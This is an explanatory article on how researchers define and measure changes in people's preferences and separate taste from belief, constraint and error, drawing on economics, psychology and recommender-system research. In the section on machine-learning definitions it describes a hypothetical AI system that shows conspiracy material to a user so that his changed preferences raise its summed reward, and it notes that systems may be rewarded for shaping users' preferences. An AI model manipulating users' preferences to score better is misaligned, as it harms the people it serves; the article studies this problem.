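# How to measure changes in people's preferences and find their causes

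## What preferences are and why a change in them is hard to observe

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another, such as tea over coffee or a small flat near work over a large one far away. Economists explain choices by preferences, psychologists study some preferences as features of personality, and some moral philosophers judge how well a person's life goes by how far it satisfies their preferences. Preferences seem to change. Games that delight a child may bore the same person at thirty, and people who emigrate, fall ill or have children often report wanting different things afterwards. It is hard to show that a preference has changed, or to find the cause, because nobody can observe a preference directly. Researchers observe what people say and do, and both can change for reasons that have little to do with what people value.

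This difficulty has practical consequences. An economist who judges a cycling subsidy by how well it gives people what they want has to know whether it also changed what they want, since the subsidy may look like a success by their new preferences and a waste by their old ones. Psychologists want to know which preferences settle early in life and which keep changing. In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) ask whether a person's willingness to take risks is about as stable over time as intelligence, or closer to a passing emotional state. Designers of recommender systems and chatbots tune their systems to users' clicks, ratings and conversations. If a system has changed users' preferences, designers who treat this data as evidence of what users wanted all along will be mistaken, and may reward the system for causing the change.

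### Preference, utility and two kinds of evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a person's view of which of at least two options is better, rather than of what is true. Ana, for example, can get to work by bicycle or by bus and ranks the bicycle first. Her ranking depends on what each trip brings her, such as exercise, a dry coat or twenty minutes with a book. Here, a taste means how much a person values such an outcome for itself, with beliefs and constraints held fixed. The distinction matters because a person's ranking of concrete things can reverse even when their tastes do not change. In the encyclopedia's example, whether someone prefers a load of wood or a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or build a shelter.

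Economists often write a preference as a utility function, a rule that gives preferred options higher numbers. If Ana prefers the bicycle to the bus, then u(bicycle) > u(bus). Only the order matters, so 2 and 1 represent her preference as well as 100 and 1 do. For a finite list of options, such a function exists only if the person can compare any two of them and the comparisons don't run in a circle. When outcomes are uncertain, order alone is not enough. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to build utilities in which the size of the differences also matters, so that one can average them over the possible outcomes.

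Evidence about Ana's ranking comes in two forms. If an interviewer asks how she would rather travel and she answers "by bicycle", she has given a stated preference, a term that also covers hypothetical choices. If she rides the bicycle on Monday morning, she has made a choice with real consequences, and a preference inferred from such a choice is called a revealed preference. The word "revealed" overstates what an observer can see. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* points out that both kinds of preference are unobservable and differ only in that the revealed kind refers to an immediate, actual choice.

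In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the hidden part and defining preferences by choices. Economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and one important argument against the idea is that choices also depend on beliefs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dry bike ride is worth 10 to Ana, a wet ride −10 and the bus 4, and that p is the chance she gives to dry weather. Cycling is then worth 10p − 10(1 − p) to her on average. At p = 0.8 that is 6, so she cycles. One week she takes the bus instead. She may have come to distrust the forecast, which lowers p to 0.6 and the value of cycling to 2. Or she may still put p at 0.8 but enjoy a dry ride less, at 7 instead of 10, which lowers the value of cycling to 3.6. The first is a change of belief and the second a change of taste, but an observer who sees only that she took the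 bus can't tell which occurred.

Manski (2004) makes the general point in *Measuring Expectations* that observed choices may fit many different combinations of preferences and expectations. Economists had usually dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations are objectively correct, but Manski thought they often had enormous difficulty defending that assumption. Manski proposed asking people for their probabilities and using the answers alongside their choices. That would distinguish between the two explanations of Ana's week, provided she can say roughly what she expects.

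Asking her directly what she prefers does not solve the problem. We can treat her answer as a report from someone with privileged access to her own mind, or as one more piece of behaviour with its own causes. She may say "bicycle" because it is sunny, or because the interviewer is carrying a helmet.

### From a preference to an answer or a choice

A causal diagram is a set of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to its effect. For the present problem a simple one will do:

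- tastes and beliefs → the ranking of concrete options
- the ranking, constraints, exposure and error → the choice
- the ranking, the wording of the question, the answers on offer and error → the stated answer

A constraint is anything that limits which options a person can take, such as income, prices or availability. If someone steals Ana's bicycle, she will take the bus, whatever she prefers. Exposure is the set of options she was shown. If a journey planner lists only bus routes, some people who would have cycled will take the bus. Error covers anything else that makes her choice or answer differ from her preference, such as oversleeping or ticking the wrong box. Constraints and exposure affect answers as well as choices, because people asked what they would prefer tend to think of what they can afford or have recently seen.

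The researcher has to reason backwards from the last item in each line to the first, often with one observation and several unknowns. A supposed influence on preferences can enter at any point in the diagram. An advertising campaign might make cycling more attractive for its own sake, correct a false belief about accidents, or remind people that they own a bicycle. Researchers disagree about whether a reversal that comes entirely from new beliefs should count as a change of preference. The diagram is also accurate only if a ranking exists before anyone asks about it. Some psychologists hold that people construct many preferences on the spot. If they are right, the diagram also needs an arrow from the question to the ranking.

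### A month of talking to a chatbot

One recent finding shows how many explanations a simple change in answers can have. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, worked with OpenAI to have people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick a chatbot, a human online, a human in person or no preference, and they could tick more than one. Among the 981 people in the analysis, the share choosing the AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. So after a month of talking to a chatbot, more people say they would take a personal problem to an AI. Several things could have produced that answer:

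- Tastes changed. Some participants came to value for its own sake the kind of conversation a chatbot offers, or to care less for human company.
- Beliefs changed. They learnt that the replies were kinder or more useful than they had expected. In shorter experiments by the same team, five minutes with an AI were enough to raise ratings of its emotional support by about one point on a seven-point scale.
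- Constraints changed. A friend moved away, a therapist's waiting list grew, or a month's practice made the chatbot less trouble to use.
- Exposure changed. A daily email kept the chatbot in view, and it came to mind when the question came round again.
- Habit formed. Having turned to the chatbot 28 times, people found the next time easier, whatever they thought of it.
- The question changed its meaning. On day 1 "chatbot" may have called up a bank's help window, and on day 28 the program they had just been talking to.
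- Participants guessed what the researchers hoped to hear.
- Something happened outside the study that month, such as a wave of news stories about AI and therapy.
- Chance played a part. People who are nearly indifferent tick a box one month and leave it blank the next.

The researchers enrolled 2,539 people and analysed 981. The same 981 people answered both surveys, so the rise among them cannot be explained by a change in who answered. But people who disliked the daily conversations may have been more likely to drop out, and the rise might have been smaller if they had stayed. The answer also isn't quite a ranking, because someone who ticks both the chatbot and the human has not said which they prefer.

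These explanations call for different responses. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI system that detects an emotional conversation could encourage the user to reach out to other people too. The case for this feature looks stronger if users are coming to value human company less than if they have correctly learned that a chatbot is a decent listener late at night.

### Four causal tools

The effect of the month on one participant is the difference between the answer she gave on day 28 and the answer she would have given that day had she spent the month differently. The second answer is a counterfactual, an outcome that would have occurred under different conditions, so no one can observe it. Researchers can at best estimate an average effect over many people. In work on preferences, the unobserved quantity is the counterfactual baseline, the course a person's preferences would have taken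 without the influence under study. Anyone who credits the chatbot with the whole rise from 25.4% to 31.9% assumes that this baseline was flat.

Random assignment supplies the missing average. If a coin toss decides who talks to the chatbot about personal matters, the groups differ at the outset only by chance, so one group's average answer can stand in for what the other group's would have been. The method has two limits here. First, it measures only the effect of the difference between the groups. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned the topic of conversation, and every group used the chatbot, so their comparison can show the effect of what people talked about but not the effect of having a chatbot. Second, it measures the effect on people's answers, and an experiment can prove that personal conversations changed those answers without showing whether they did so by changing tastes or beliefs.

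Outside experiments, the usual worry is a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more and may also be readier to confide in one, so heavy users would favour the AI even if the conversations had no effect. Comparing equally lonely people helps if the researcher has measured loneliness well. But adjusting for every variable in the data set can make the estimate worse. *Thinking Clearly About Correlations and Causation* warns psychologists against controlling for mediators, which lie on the path from cause to effect, and colliders, which are effects of two other variables. Beliefs about chatbots are a mediator if the conversations work by changing them, and a researcher who holds beliefs fixed removes that part of the effect. (A researcher asking only about tastes wants to remove it, though the adjustment can introduce other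 biases.) Staying in the study could be a collider if both the assigned topic and a liking for AI affect who stays. Researchers who study preference change also use "confounder" more loosely, for any rival cause that changes answers or behaviour without changing tastes. Random assignment deals with confounders in the strict sense, but it does not remove a rival cause that the treatment itself sets off, such as a change in beliefs.

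Difference-in-differences is used when two groups start from different levels. The researcher measures both groups before and after the treatment, then subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the treated group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call it arguably the most popular quasi-experimental design, meaning one that imitates an experiment without random assignment. Two groups from the chatbot study make a convenient example, although that study was randomised. The figures are the percentages of each group choosing the AI for personal issues.

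| Assigned topic | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 | 43.2 | +11.6 |
| Non-personal | 20.2 | 19.0 | −1.2 |

The estimate is 11.6 − (−1.2) = 12.8 percentage points. If the personal group had fallen by 1.2 points, as the other group did, it would have ended at 30.4% instead of 43.2%. Comparing only the final figures would have given 24.2 points, nearly twice as much, because the groups were already 11.4 points apart on day 1. If the groups were roughly equal in size, chance alone would seldom produce a starting gap that wide, so uneven dropout may have contributed to it.

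The subtraction relies on the assumption of parallel trends, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) set it out for two groups and two periods, along with a second assumption, that people do not change their behaviour in anticipation of the treatment. The scale also matters. If both groups would have fallen by the same proportion instead of the same number of points, the estimate becomes 13.5. The difference is small here, but it is large when the groups start far apart and the comparison group changes a good deal. Researchers with several earlier surveys usually check whether the groups were moving in parallel before the treatment. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) cautions that passing this check does not prove the assumption, because trends can be parallel before the treatment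 and diverge afterwards. For example, two groups of chatbot users might give matching answers for a year, and then a news story about AI therapy might reach mostly one of them during the month in which the effect is measured.

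## Stating what would count as a change

Whether the 12.8 percentage points in the chatbot study amount to a change in preferences depends on what we mean by one, and researchers mean several different things. "A month with a chatbot changed people's preferences" is too vague to test. A testable version has to settle five matters:

- Whose preferences. The claim may concern the 981 people who answered both surveys, or everyone who might use a chatbot. A group's average can also stay flat while its members change in opposite directions.
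- Over what. "Confiding in a chatbot" could mean this chatbot or any chatbot, about a bereavement or a bad day at work, with a friend within reach or without one.
- Which component. The change may lie in the ranking of concrete options, in the beliefs behind it, or in the tastes.
- Over what period. A difference on the morning after the last conversation may be gone a month later.
- Compared with what. The comparison may be with the same people earlier, with other people now, or with a counterfactual baseline.

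A more precise claim might be that, among adults who finish 28 days of daily use, talking about personal rather than non-personal matters makes them value being comforted by a chatbot more, given the same belief about how likely it is to comfort them. The difference would also have to last three months. If the two groups differ only in how helpful they expect the chatbot to be, the claim is false, even if the 12.8-point result is reliable.

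### Fixed tastes

Some economists would settle the third matter in advance by ruling out tastes as an explanation. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". In their view, an economist who sees behaviour change should keep looking for a change in incomes or prices, including prices that aren't posted in any shop, rather than give up the search by calling it a change of taste.

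Stigler and Becker argue that people value market goods only for what they can produce by combining them with time and skill. They call these products commodities. Music appreciation is one example. Nobody sells it, but it has a shadow price, which is the time and other resources a person needs to produce one more unit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a novice gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of listening. After a year of listening, she has built up a stock of skill, or consumption capital, and the same hour yields two units. She values a unit of appreciation as much as before, but its shadow price has fallen from an hour to half an hour, so she consumes more of it, as she would of any good whose price fell. Whether she also spends more hours listening depends on how strongly her demand responds to the price.

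In Stigler and Becker's account of heroin, each dose reduces the user's capital, which is the capacity for later euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more of the drug. If demand for euphoria responds little to its price, the user takes more heroin and gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker treat habit as a way to save on the cost of gathering information, and advertising as another change in price. They write the shadow price of a commodity as p/g, where p is the price of the product and g is how much of the commodity the buyer gets from one unit of the product. If a watch costs 100 and an advertisement raises g, here the prestige the buyer gets from the watch, from 1 to 1.25, a unit of prestige costs 80 instead of 100. But g depends on what the buyer believes about the watch, which may be false, so a good deal of what the theory counts as price is belief.

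Stigler and Becker grant that nobody can prove the thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by whether it gives more useful results than its rival. Some of its implications can be tested, such as the prediction that a tax will reduce an addict's consumption only a little if the addiction is like heroin, but a lot if it is like music. The general thesis is much harder to test, because researchers can reconcile fixed tastes with almost any behaviour by assuming unobserved skills and commodities. Heroin is also an awkward example for the thesis, because a drug that alters the brain could change what the user values as well as the user's capacity for euphoria. A fixed-taste model that fits the user's behaviour does not rule this out.

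In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, named after Stigler and Becker's paper, Dasgupta, Gangadharan and colleagues (2014) used a randomised programme that changed people's opportunities, then looked for changes in their attitudes. The results over time for risk-taking and competitiveness were consistent with the Stigler-Becker framework, but confidence seemed to depend on past experiences. Attitudes also differed considerably between people at any one time, which fits poorly with the claim that everyone has much the same tastes.

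### Information, beliefs and desires

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009), the philosopher Richard Bradley treats fixed tastes as one possibility among several. He sets out three models, each allowing more to change than the one before. For example, Ben used to ring a friend when he had a personal problem, and now he opens a chatbot.

1. Classical conditioning allows only new information. Ben has had a month of conversations and found that most of them helped.
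2. Jeffrey conditioning, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also allows changes in prior beliefs, the assumptions a person brings to the evidence. Ben stops assuming that a program can have nothing useful to offer about grief, though no particular fact has refuted him.
3. Generalised conditioning also allows changes in fundamental desires. Ben comes to value, for itself, being heard by something that never gets tired of him.

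In the first two models, Ben's tastes stay fixed and only his ranking of the chatbot and the friend changes. New information can also cause a change of the third kind. If Ben learns that his friend has repeated a secret, he may come to believe that the friend is indiscreet, and he may also stop enjoying confiding in people at all. So finding that Ben received news before the change does not show that only his beliefs changed.

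The models are easy to tell apart in theory but hard to tell apart in data, for the same reason as in the example of Ana's bus ride. Suppose a conversation with the chatbot is worth 10 to Ben if it helps him and 0 if it doesn't. He puts the chance of help at 0.5, so the conversation has an expected value of 5. Ringing the friend is worth 6, so he rings. A month later the expected value of the conversation is 8, so he opens the chatbot.

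| | Chance of help | Value of help | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
| After, if his belief changed | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| After, if his taste changed | 0.5 | 16 | 8 |

Ben makes the same choice in the last two rows whatever sure alternative we set against this conversation, so we cannot tell those rows apart by recording more choices of this kind. Any other chance and value that multiply to 8, such as 0.64 and 12.5, would also fit his choices. So would the first row's figures if a useless conversation is now worth 6 to him instead of 0, perhaps because he has come to enjoy the typing. An observer who sees only the switch knows even less, just that Ben now values the chatbot more than the friend. The conversation may still be worth 5 and the friend may have dropped to 4.

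A choice with a certain outcome can separate the two rows. If offered guaranteed help in exchange for something worth 12, Ben would accept if his taste had changed (16 against 12) and refuse if only his belief had (10 against 12). Laboratory experiments can separate taste from belief by using prizes with announced odds, provided people believe the odds. Outside the laboratory, nobody can guarantee that a conversation will help, so the researcher has to ask Ben how likely he thinks it is to help, as Manski proposed, and rely on his answer.

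Besides a person's beliefs, their rationality is unknown. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both how rational a person is and what the person prefers. Ben may value the friend more than the chatbot but open the chatbot by mistake or out of laziness, and his record of choices would look the same as if he preferred the chatbot.

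The generality of Bradley's third model has a cost for anyone who wants to test it. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, gives the formula for a pure preference change, in which beliefs stay fixed:

v\*(X) = v(X) + Σ [v\*(Aᵢ) − v(Aᵢ)] × p(Aᵢ | X)

Here X is an option, the Aᵢ are its possible outcomes, v is desirability, p(Aᵢ | X) is the chance of each outcome given the option, and the asterisk marks desirabilities after the change. For Ben this gives 5 + (16 − 10) × 0.5 = 8, as in the last row of the table. Grüne-Yanoff also notes that some version of generalised conditioning can represent any revision of beliefs and desires. No observation could therefore refute the model, and a good fit is no evidence that desires changed. The two narrower models can be refuted, since both are wrong about Ben if his ranking reverses while his beliefs stay the same.

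Grüne-Yanoff's own example raises a further problem, about what a single reversal means. Someone prefers Afghan food to Bangladeshi and Bangladeshi to Chinese. After sampling the menus she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. To stay consistent she must change at least one other comparison, and three new orders would do:

- Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi
- Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan
- Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan

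In the first case, Chinese food has risen above the other two, while in the second, Afghan food has fallen below them. A survey that includes only Chinese and Afghan food can't show whether people have come to like one more or the other less. The same is true of a survey that offers only a chatbot and a human.

### A change in what counts

Bradley's third model allows desires to change but does not explain why they would. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, offer a mechanism. They describe each option by its position on several dimensions, only some of which matter to a given person at a given time. These are the motivationally salient dimensions. A casual wine drinker may go by colour, sweetness and price, and ignore acidity and oak even if the label mentions them. The utility of an option x is the sum of its values on the salient dimensions alone:

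u(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), summed over the salient dimensions j

Their example is the move from large cars to small ones. Suppose an SUV scores 8 for convenience and 3 for energy efficiency, and a small car scores 4 and 9 (the scores are invented). A buyer who cares only about convenience picks the SUV, by 8 to 4. If efficiency becomes salient as well, the buyer adds the two scores and picks the small car, by 13 to 11. The buyer's taste has changed, but not their knowledge of the cars, since everyone already knew that SUVs burn a lot of fuel.

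Dietrich and List give two reasons for not treating such cases as hidden learning. First, a dimension can come to matter less to someone as well as more. A poor person who grows rich may stop caring about poverty without forgetting any facts about it, and ordinary learning does not reverse in this way. Second, a theorist could still redescribe each case as new information, but only by assuming that people have beliefs about a much larger and stranger set of possibilities, which Dietrich and List find psychologically implausible.

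The model also makes a prediction that Stigler and Becker's general thesis does not. If the only change was that efficiency became salient, buyers should not reverse their ranking of two equally efficient cars. If they do, something else changed too. The car example is weaker as evidence, because fuel prices rose in the same years. Dietrich and List write that one can "presumably" find a change in preference after allowing for the cost of petrol, but they do not measure it.

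### Averages, rank order and passing variation

The period and the comparison need the same care as the component, because "people's preferences are stable" has several meanings that can come apart. Suppose three people rate their willingness to take risks at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. Ten years later they give 1, 4 and 7. The average has fallen by a point, yet the most cautious person is still the most cautious. If they had given 8, 5 and 2 instead, the average would have been the same as before and their order would have reversed. An economist who wants to predict total demand for insurance would call only the first case a change. A psychologist who thinks of risk tolerance as a trait would be struck by the second. (This is the rank order of people on a scale, and has nothing to do with how one person ranks options.)

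In *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, Schildberg-Hörisch (2018) builds a framework on this difference. She reviews the evidence and finds that risk preferences are persistent and moderately stable, which falls short of the perfect stability that standard economic theory assumes. She proposes adopting psychology's definition of stability, which allows people's levels of risk preference to change as long as their ranking relative to one another stays largely the same. In her framework, each person has a distribution of risk preferences instead of a single value. The mean is fairly stable but can shift with age or after a shock such as an economic crisis or a natural disaster. Stress, emotion or depleted self-control causes systematic variation around the mean.

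A before-and-after comparison can therefore show a difference even when a person's mean has not changed. If her mean is 5 and stress takes a point off, she will score 5 on a calm day and 4 during exam week. The difference is real in that she would turn down bets in exam week that she would otherwise take. Measurement error is a separate source of differences. To claim a lasting change, a researcher needs several measurements before the event and several after, or at least a reason to think that people were in similar states both times.

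*ELBO_TDS* (2025), a paper on industrial recommender systems, starts from a similar idea. It assumes that, within a manageable period, stable hidden factors govern users' preferences while other factors cause short-term fluctuations around a stable core. It supports this with production data in which most fluctuations stayed within bounds and did not build up over time. But the bounds were loose. For most items, the variation in the three-day average click-through rate had a standard deviation of less than four times its mean, which leaves room for very large swings. Click-through rates also depend on what the system displays, so they could stay steady while preferences change if the system adjusts to those changes.

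### Definitions in machine learning

People who build recommender systems need a definition that a computer can apply to a very large number of users. One approach gives each user a preference vector, a list of numbers for how strongly the user leans towards different kinds of content, and lets it vary with time. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2023) divide a user's history into short periods and distinguish three things in each period t. X_t is what the user clicked or bought, Z_t is the user's preference, and E_t stands for circumstances that the system cannot observe, such as a pregnancy. A change in E_t shifts Z_t, and Z_t determines X_t. (Estimating Z_t from logged clicks is a problem of its own.)

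This separates the preference from the click. But in Wang and colleagues' diagram, circumstances affect clicks only through preferences, so if a discount leads people to buy prams, the model will treat this as a new preference for prams. They also leave out any effect of past clicks on later preferences, because they judge it weak and want a simple model, and this excludes any taste that people acquire by consuming something. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) instead models a preference vector that moves towards whatever the system recommends, by an amount that depends on the user's sensitivity. The paper assumes this sensitivity is positive, so its model can help researchers work out what influence would lead to, but it cannot show that any influence occurs.

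Another approach defines change as a shift in the distribution of behaviour, without reference to a hidden preference. *MEMOIR* (2026) splits Amazon reviews of electronics, clothing, shoes and jewellery into successive time windows and compares the mix of product categories between each user's neighbouring windows. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which in bits ranges from 0 for identical mixes to 1 for mixes with no categories in common. The mean was 0.795, and in the median case every item in a window was new to the user. *MEMOIR* concludes that evolving preferences are "a dominant behavioral pattern".

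The figures do not support that conclusion. Suppose a shopper's tastes never change, and she buys one thing per window and is equally likely to choose any of five categories. Her purchases in two neighbouring windows will fall in different categories four times out of five, so her average divergence will be 0.8. With more purchases per window the divergence would be lower, but chance alone would still produce some. The novelty figure does not support the conclusion either, because few people buy and review the same pair of headphones twice. A shift in the mix of purchases may be what a designer needs to predict the next purchase, but defining preference change this way means that a shopper who has finished furnishing a flat counts as someone whose tastes have changed.

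The most explicit definition comes from research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. It extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of step-by-step decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is given the present state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. The reward function never changes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. They define a Dynamic Reward MDP as

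M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of states of the world, such as what is on a user's screen.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could be in, and θ_t is the person's state at time t.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI system.
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t) is the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, given the present ones and the action. Influence enters here, because the action can affect θ.
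- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) is the score a person in cognitive state θ gives to a step. There is one such function for each θ, so the same step can be good under one and bad under another.

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob initially scores exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores further exposure at +100. If we add up the scores he gives at each step, three steps of exposure total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that maximises this sum will convert him. By his original scores, the system should never show him the material. No single policy is best by both sets of scores, a condition they call normative ambiguity.

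The definition makes the AI system's possible influence explicit, which the other two approaches need not do. It does not isolate tastes, however, because Carroll and colleagues intend θ to cover anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Bob may always have wanted to know the truth and now believe that the theories are true. An estimate that θ has changed would not show whether his beliefs or his tastes had changed, just as Ben's choices did not.

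### A broad definition and four test cases

Franklin and colleagues deliberately define a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or unconscious, reflective or automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. They argue that each discipline has captured only part of what people want, and that research on behaviour has shown how much of motivation is automatic. They also worry about AI systems that manipulate people, and a definition limited to considered rankings would miss manipulation that works through habit or emotion. In their framework, preferences depend on behaviour, capability (people tend to like what they find easy) and choice architecture (the environment in which people choose).

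Four ordinary cases show where this definition and narrower ones part ways.

| Case | Ranking of concrete options | Tastes | Change under the broad definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recall notice warns that a toaster can catch fire | Reverses | Same | Yes |
| Coffee goes from £3 to £5 and a customer buys tea | Same | Same | Only if the price itself breeds dislike |
| A sandwich looks better at noon than at two | Reverses for a while | Depends on how one describes the outcome | Yes |
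| A year of listening makes someone like jazz | Reverses | Disputed | Yes |

The toaster's owner still wants toast without a fire, but she now dislikes the toaster because she has learned something about it. This fits Bradley's first model. The broad definition groups her case with the jazz example, because a belief about consequences can cause a dislike. A company that wants her to like the toaster again needs a narrower definition, because a credible repair should restore her liking for it if only her belief has changed.

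The coffee drinker would still choose coffee over tea if both were free. Even before the price rose, he would have chosen tea and £2 over coffee. His ranking is the same, and only his options have changed. Under the broad definition, whether his preferences have changed also depends on how he feels. He has a new dislike if he resents the café and the coffee starts to taste worse to him as a result, but not if he orders tea without minding, even though his purchases would be the same in both cases.

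How much a person values food as she gets hungry and then eats is the clearest example of temporary variation around a stable mean. We could also say that her preferences haven't changed, because she has always valued food more when hungry and is hungry at noon. Both descriptions fit, so a researcher has to pick one before collecting data. Surveys before and after lunch will show a change under the first description but not under the second, provided that they record how hungry people are.

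Theorists disagree about whether the jazz listener's taste has changed. For Stigler and Becker, she has acquired skill, and her taste for music appreciation is the same as before. Dietrich and List could say that harmony and improvisation, which she could always hear, have begun to matter to her. If the outcome is defined as simply hearing a jazz record, her taste has changed, because she values hearing it for itself more than she did. This dispute is partly about words, but experiments could test part of it. Stigler and Becker hold that education, like listening, can build musical skill. If they are right about jazz, lessons in following a solo should raise people's liking for it even with little extra listening. If liking instead rose with repetition among people who had not become better at following the music, a defender of fixed tastes would have to find some other skill that had improved.

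## Choosing a measure and checking that it means the same each time

To find out whether someone has come to like jazz, a researcher can ask her, count the concerts she went to last year, or see what she will pay for a ticket. One of these methods may show a change when another doesn't. Researchers have compared such measures in most detail for risk preference, which here means how much a person likes or dislikes uncertainty about an outcome.

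### Ratings, counts and choices

*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts these measures into propensity measures (self-ratings), frequency measures (frequency reports) and behavioural measures (choice tasks).

| Type | Sample item | What it captures | What else can change the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | How willing are you, in general, to take risks? | A person's view of their own attitude | Whom they compare themselves with, and which risks come to mind |
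| Frequency report | How many times did you drink alcohol in the last seven days? | Risky behaviour in daily life | Opportunity, addiction, poor memory |
| Choice task | Would you rather have €9 for certain or a coin toss between €3 and €21? | Choices among fixed options with known odds | Poor arithmetic, an artificial setting |

Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students in Innsbruck four choice tasks, one of which was a list of six options. The safest option paid €9 for certain. The other five were coin tosses, ranging from one that paid €7.50 or €12 to one that paid nothing or €24. The average payout rises from €9 to €12 over the first five options and stays at €12 for the sixth, while the gap between winning and losing keeps growing. A student who picks the toss between €6 and €15 gives up €1.50 on average to avoid a wider gap. At the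 end, the experimenters drew one of the four tasks at random and paid each student their earnings from it, which is what economists mean by an incentivised task. Bagaïni and colleagues' behavioural type also includes hypothetical bets, which yield stated rather than revealed preferences.

Only the choice task gives everyone the same options. Someone without a car can't drive recklessly, however much they might enjoy it, so a count of speeding offences partly measures car ownership. Participants in the choice task are also told the odds, so their choices depend less on differing beliefs about the risks. But the task records only a few decisions about small sums in one session. People who rate their own willingness to take risks can draw on years of memories, including risks that no experimenter could ethically offer them.

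### Reliability and change in 358 measures

Bagaïni and colleagues collected 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running panels, which follow the same people over time, with a total of 579,114 respondents. For each measure, they correlated people's scores at two different times, up to 20 years apart. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else, and a correlation of 0 would mean that earlier scores were no guide to later ones. The correlation measures only rank order, so it doesn't show whether the average level changed.

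A low correlation can come from random error or from real change. Error weakens it as much after a day as after ten years, whereas real change builds up with time. Bagaïni and colleagues used this difference to separate the two with the Meta-analytic Stability and Change model:

r = rel × [change × (stabᵗ − 1) + 1]

- r is the correlation between scores taken t years apart.
- rel is reliability, the share of the variation between people that is not random error.
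- change is the share of that reliable variation that comes from factors which can change.
- stab is how much of those factors' influence carries over from one year to the next.

At t = 0 the bracket equals 1, so r equals the reliability. Suppose, with invented figures, that change is 0.5 and stab is 0.9. After ten years the bracket is about 0.67, so a measure with a reliability of 0.61 has a correlation of 0.41, and one with a reliability of 0.25 has a correlation of 0.17. By the model, the second measure's correlation would be only 0.25 even if everyone repeated the task immediately. Someone who saw only the 0.17 might therefore overestimate how much people's attitudes to risk had changed relative to one another over the ten years.

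These two reliabilities are real estimates for self-ratings (95% interval 0.52 to 0.70) and choice tasks (0.17 to 0.34). The estimate for frequency reports was 0.60 (0.42 to 0.78). The estimated pattern of change over time was similar for all three types, so choice tasks look less stable mainly because they contain more error. Measures with several items were more reliable than single questions, but choice tasks were the least reliable type even though most of them combine many choices. Self-ratings were most stable in middle age, so whatever event is under study, researchers should expect more change in how people rank relative to one another among people in their twenties than among fifty-year-olds.

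Reliability varies widely around the average for frequency reports, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical behaviour. A reliable measure is not necessarily a good measure of taste, since a smoker's daily count may stay steady because nicotine is addictive. If a panel interviews people once a year, a real mood that lasts a week lowers the model's estimate of reliability just as a mistake in recording an answer does.

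### When one measure moves and another does not

Bagaïni and colleagues also correlated different measures taken from the same people at the same time. The averages were low:

| | Self-rating | Frequency report | Choice task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 0.41 | | |
| Frequency report | 0.06 | 0.21 | |
| Choice task | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

Random error could explain some of the low agreement, because two noisy measures of the same thing cannot agree closely. Bagaïni and colleagues found little support for this, as differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in agreement from one pair of measures to another, but error could still lower agreement for all pairs. As a rough check, the highest correlation that two measures can reach is normally the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a self-rating and a choice task this ceiling is √(0.61 × 0.25),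 or about 0.39, so error may account for a good part of why the observed correlation is only 0.15. For a self-rating and a frequency report the ceiling is about 0.60 and the observed correlation is 0.06, a gap too large for error to explain. Part of this gap probably arises because the average includes mismatched pairs, such as a question about investing and a count of drinks. Agreement was higher when two measures concerned the same area of life.

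The same problem arises with preferences about chatbots. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people talk to four AI models side by side and measured in several ways which one each person liked best. The model people rated highest was also the one they said they would pay the most for 72% of the time. People's stated favourite matched their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first or wrote to most, only about 30–39% of the time. Picking at random would give a match about 25% of the time.

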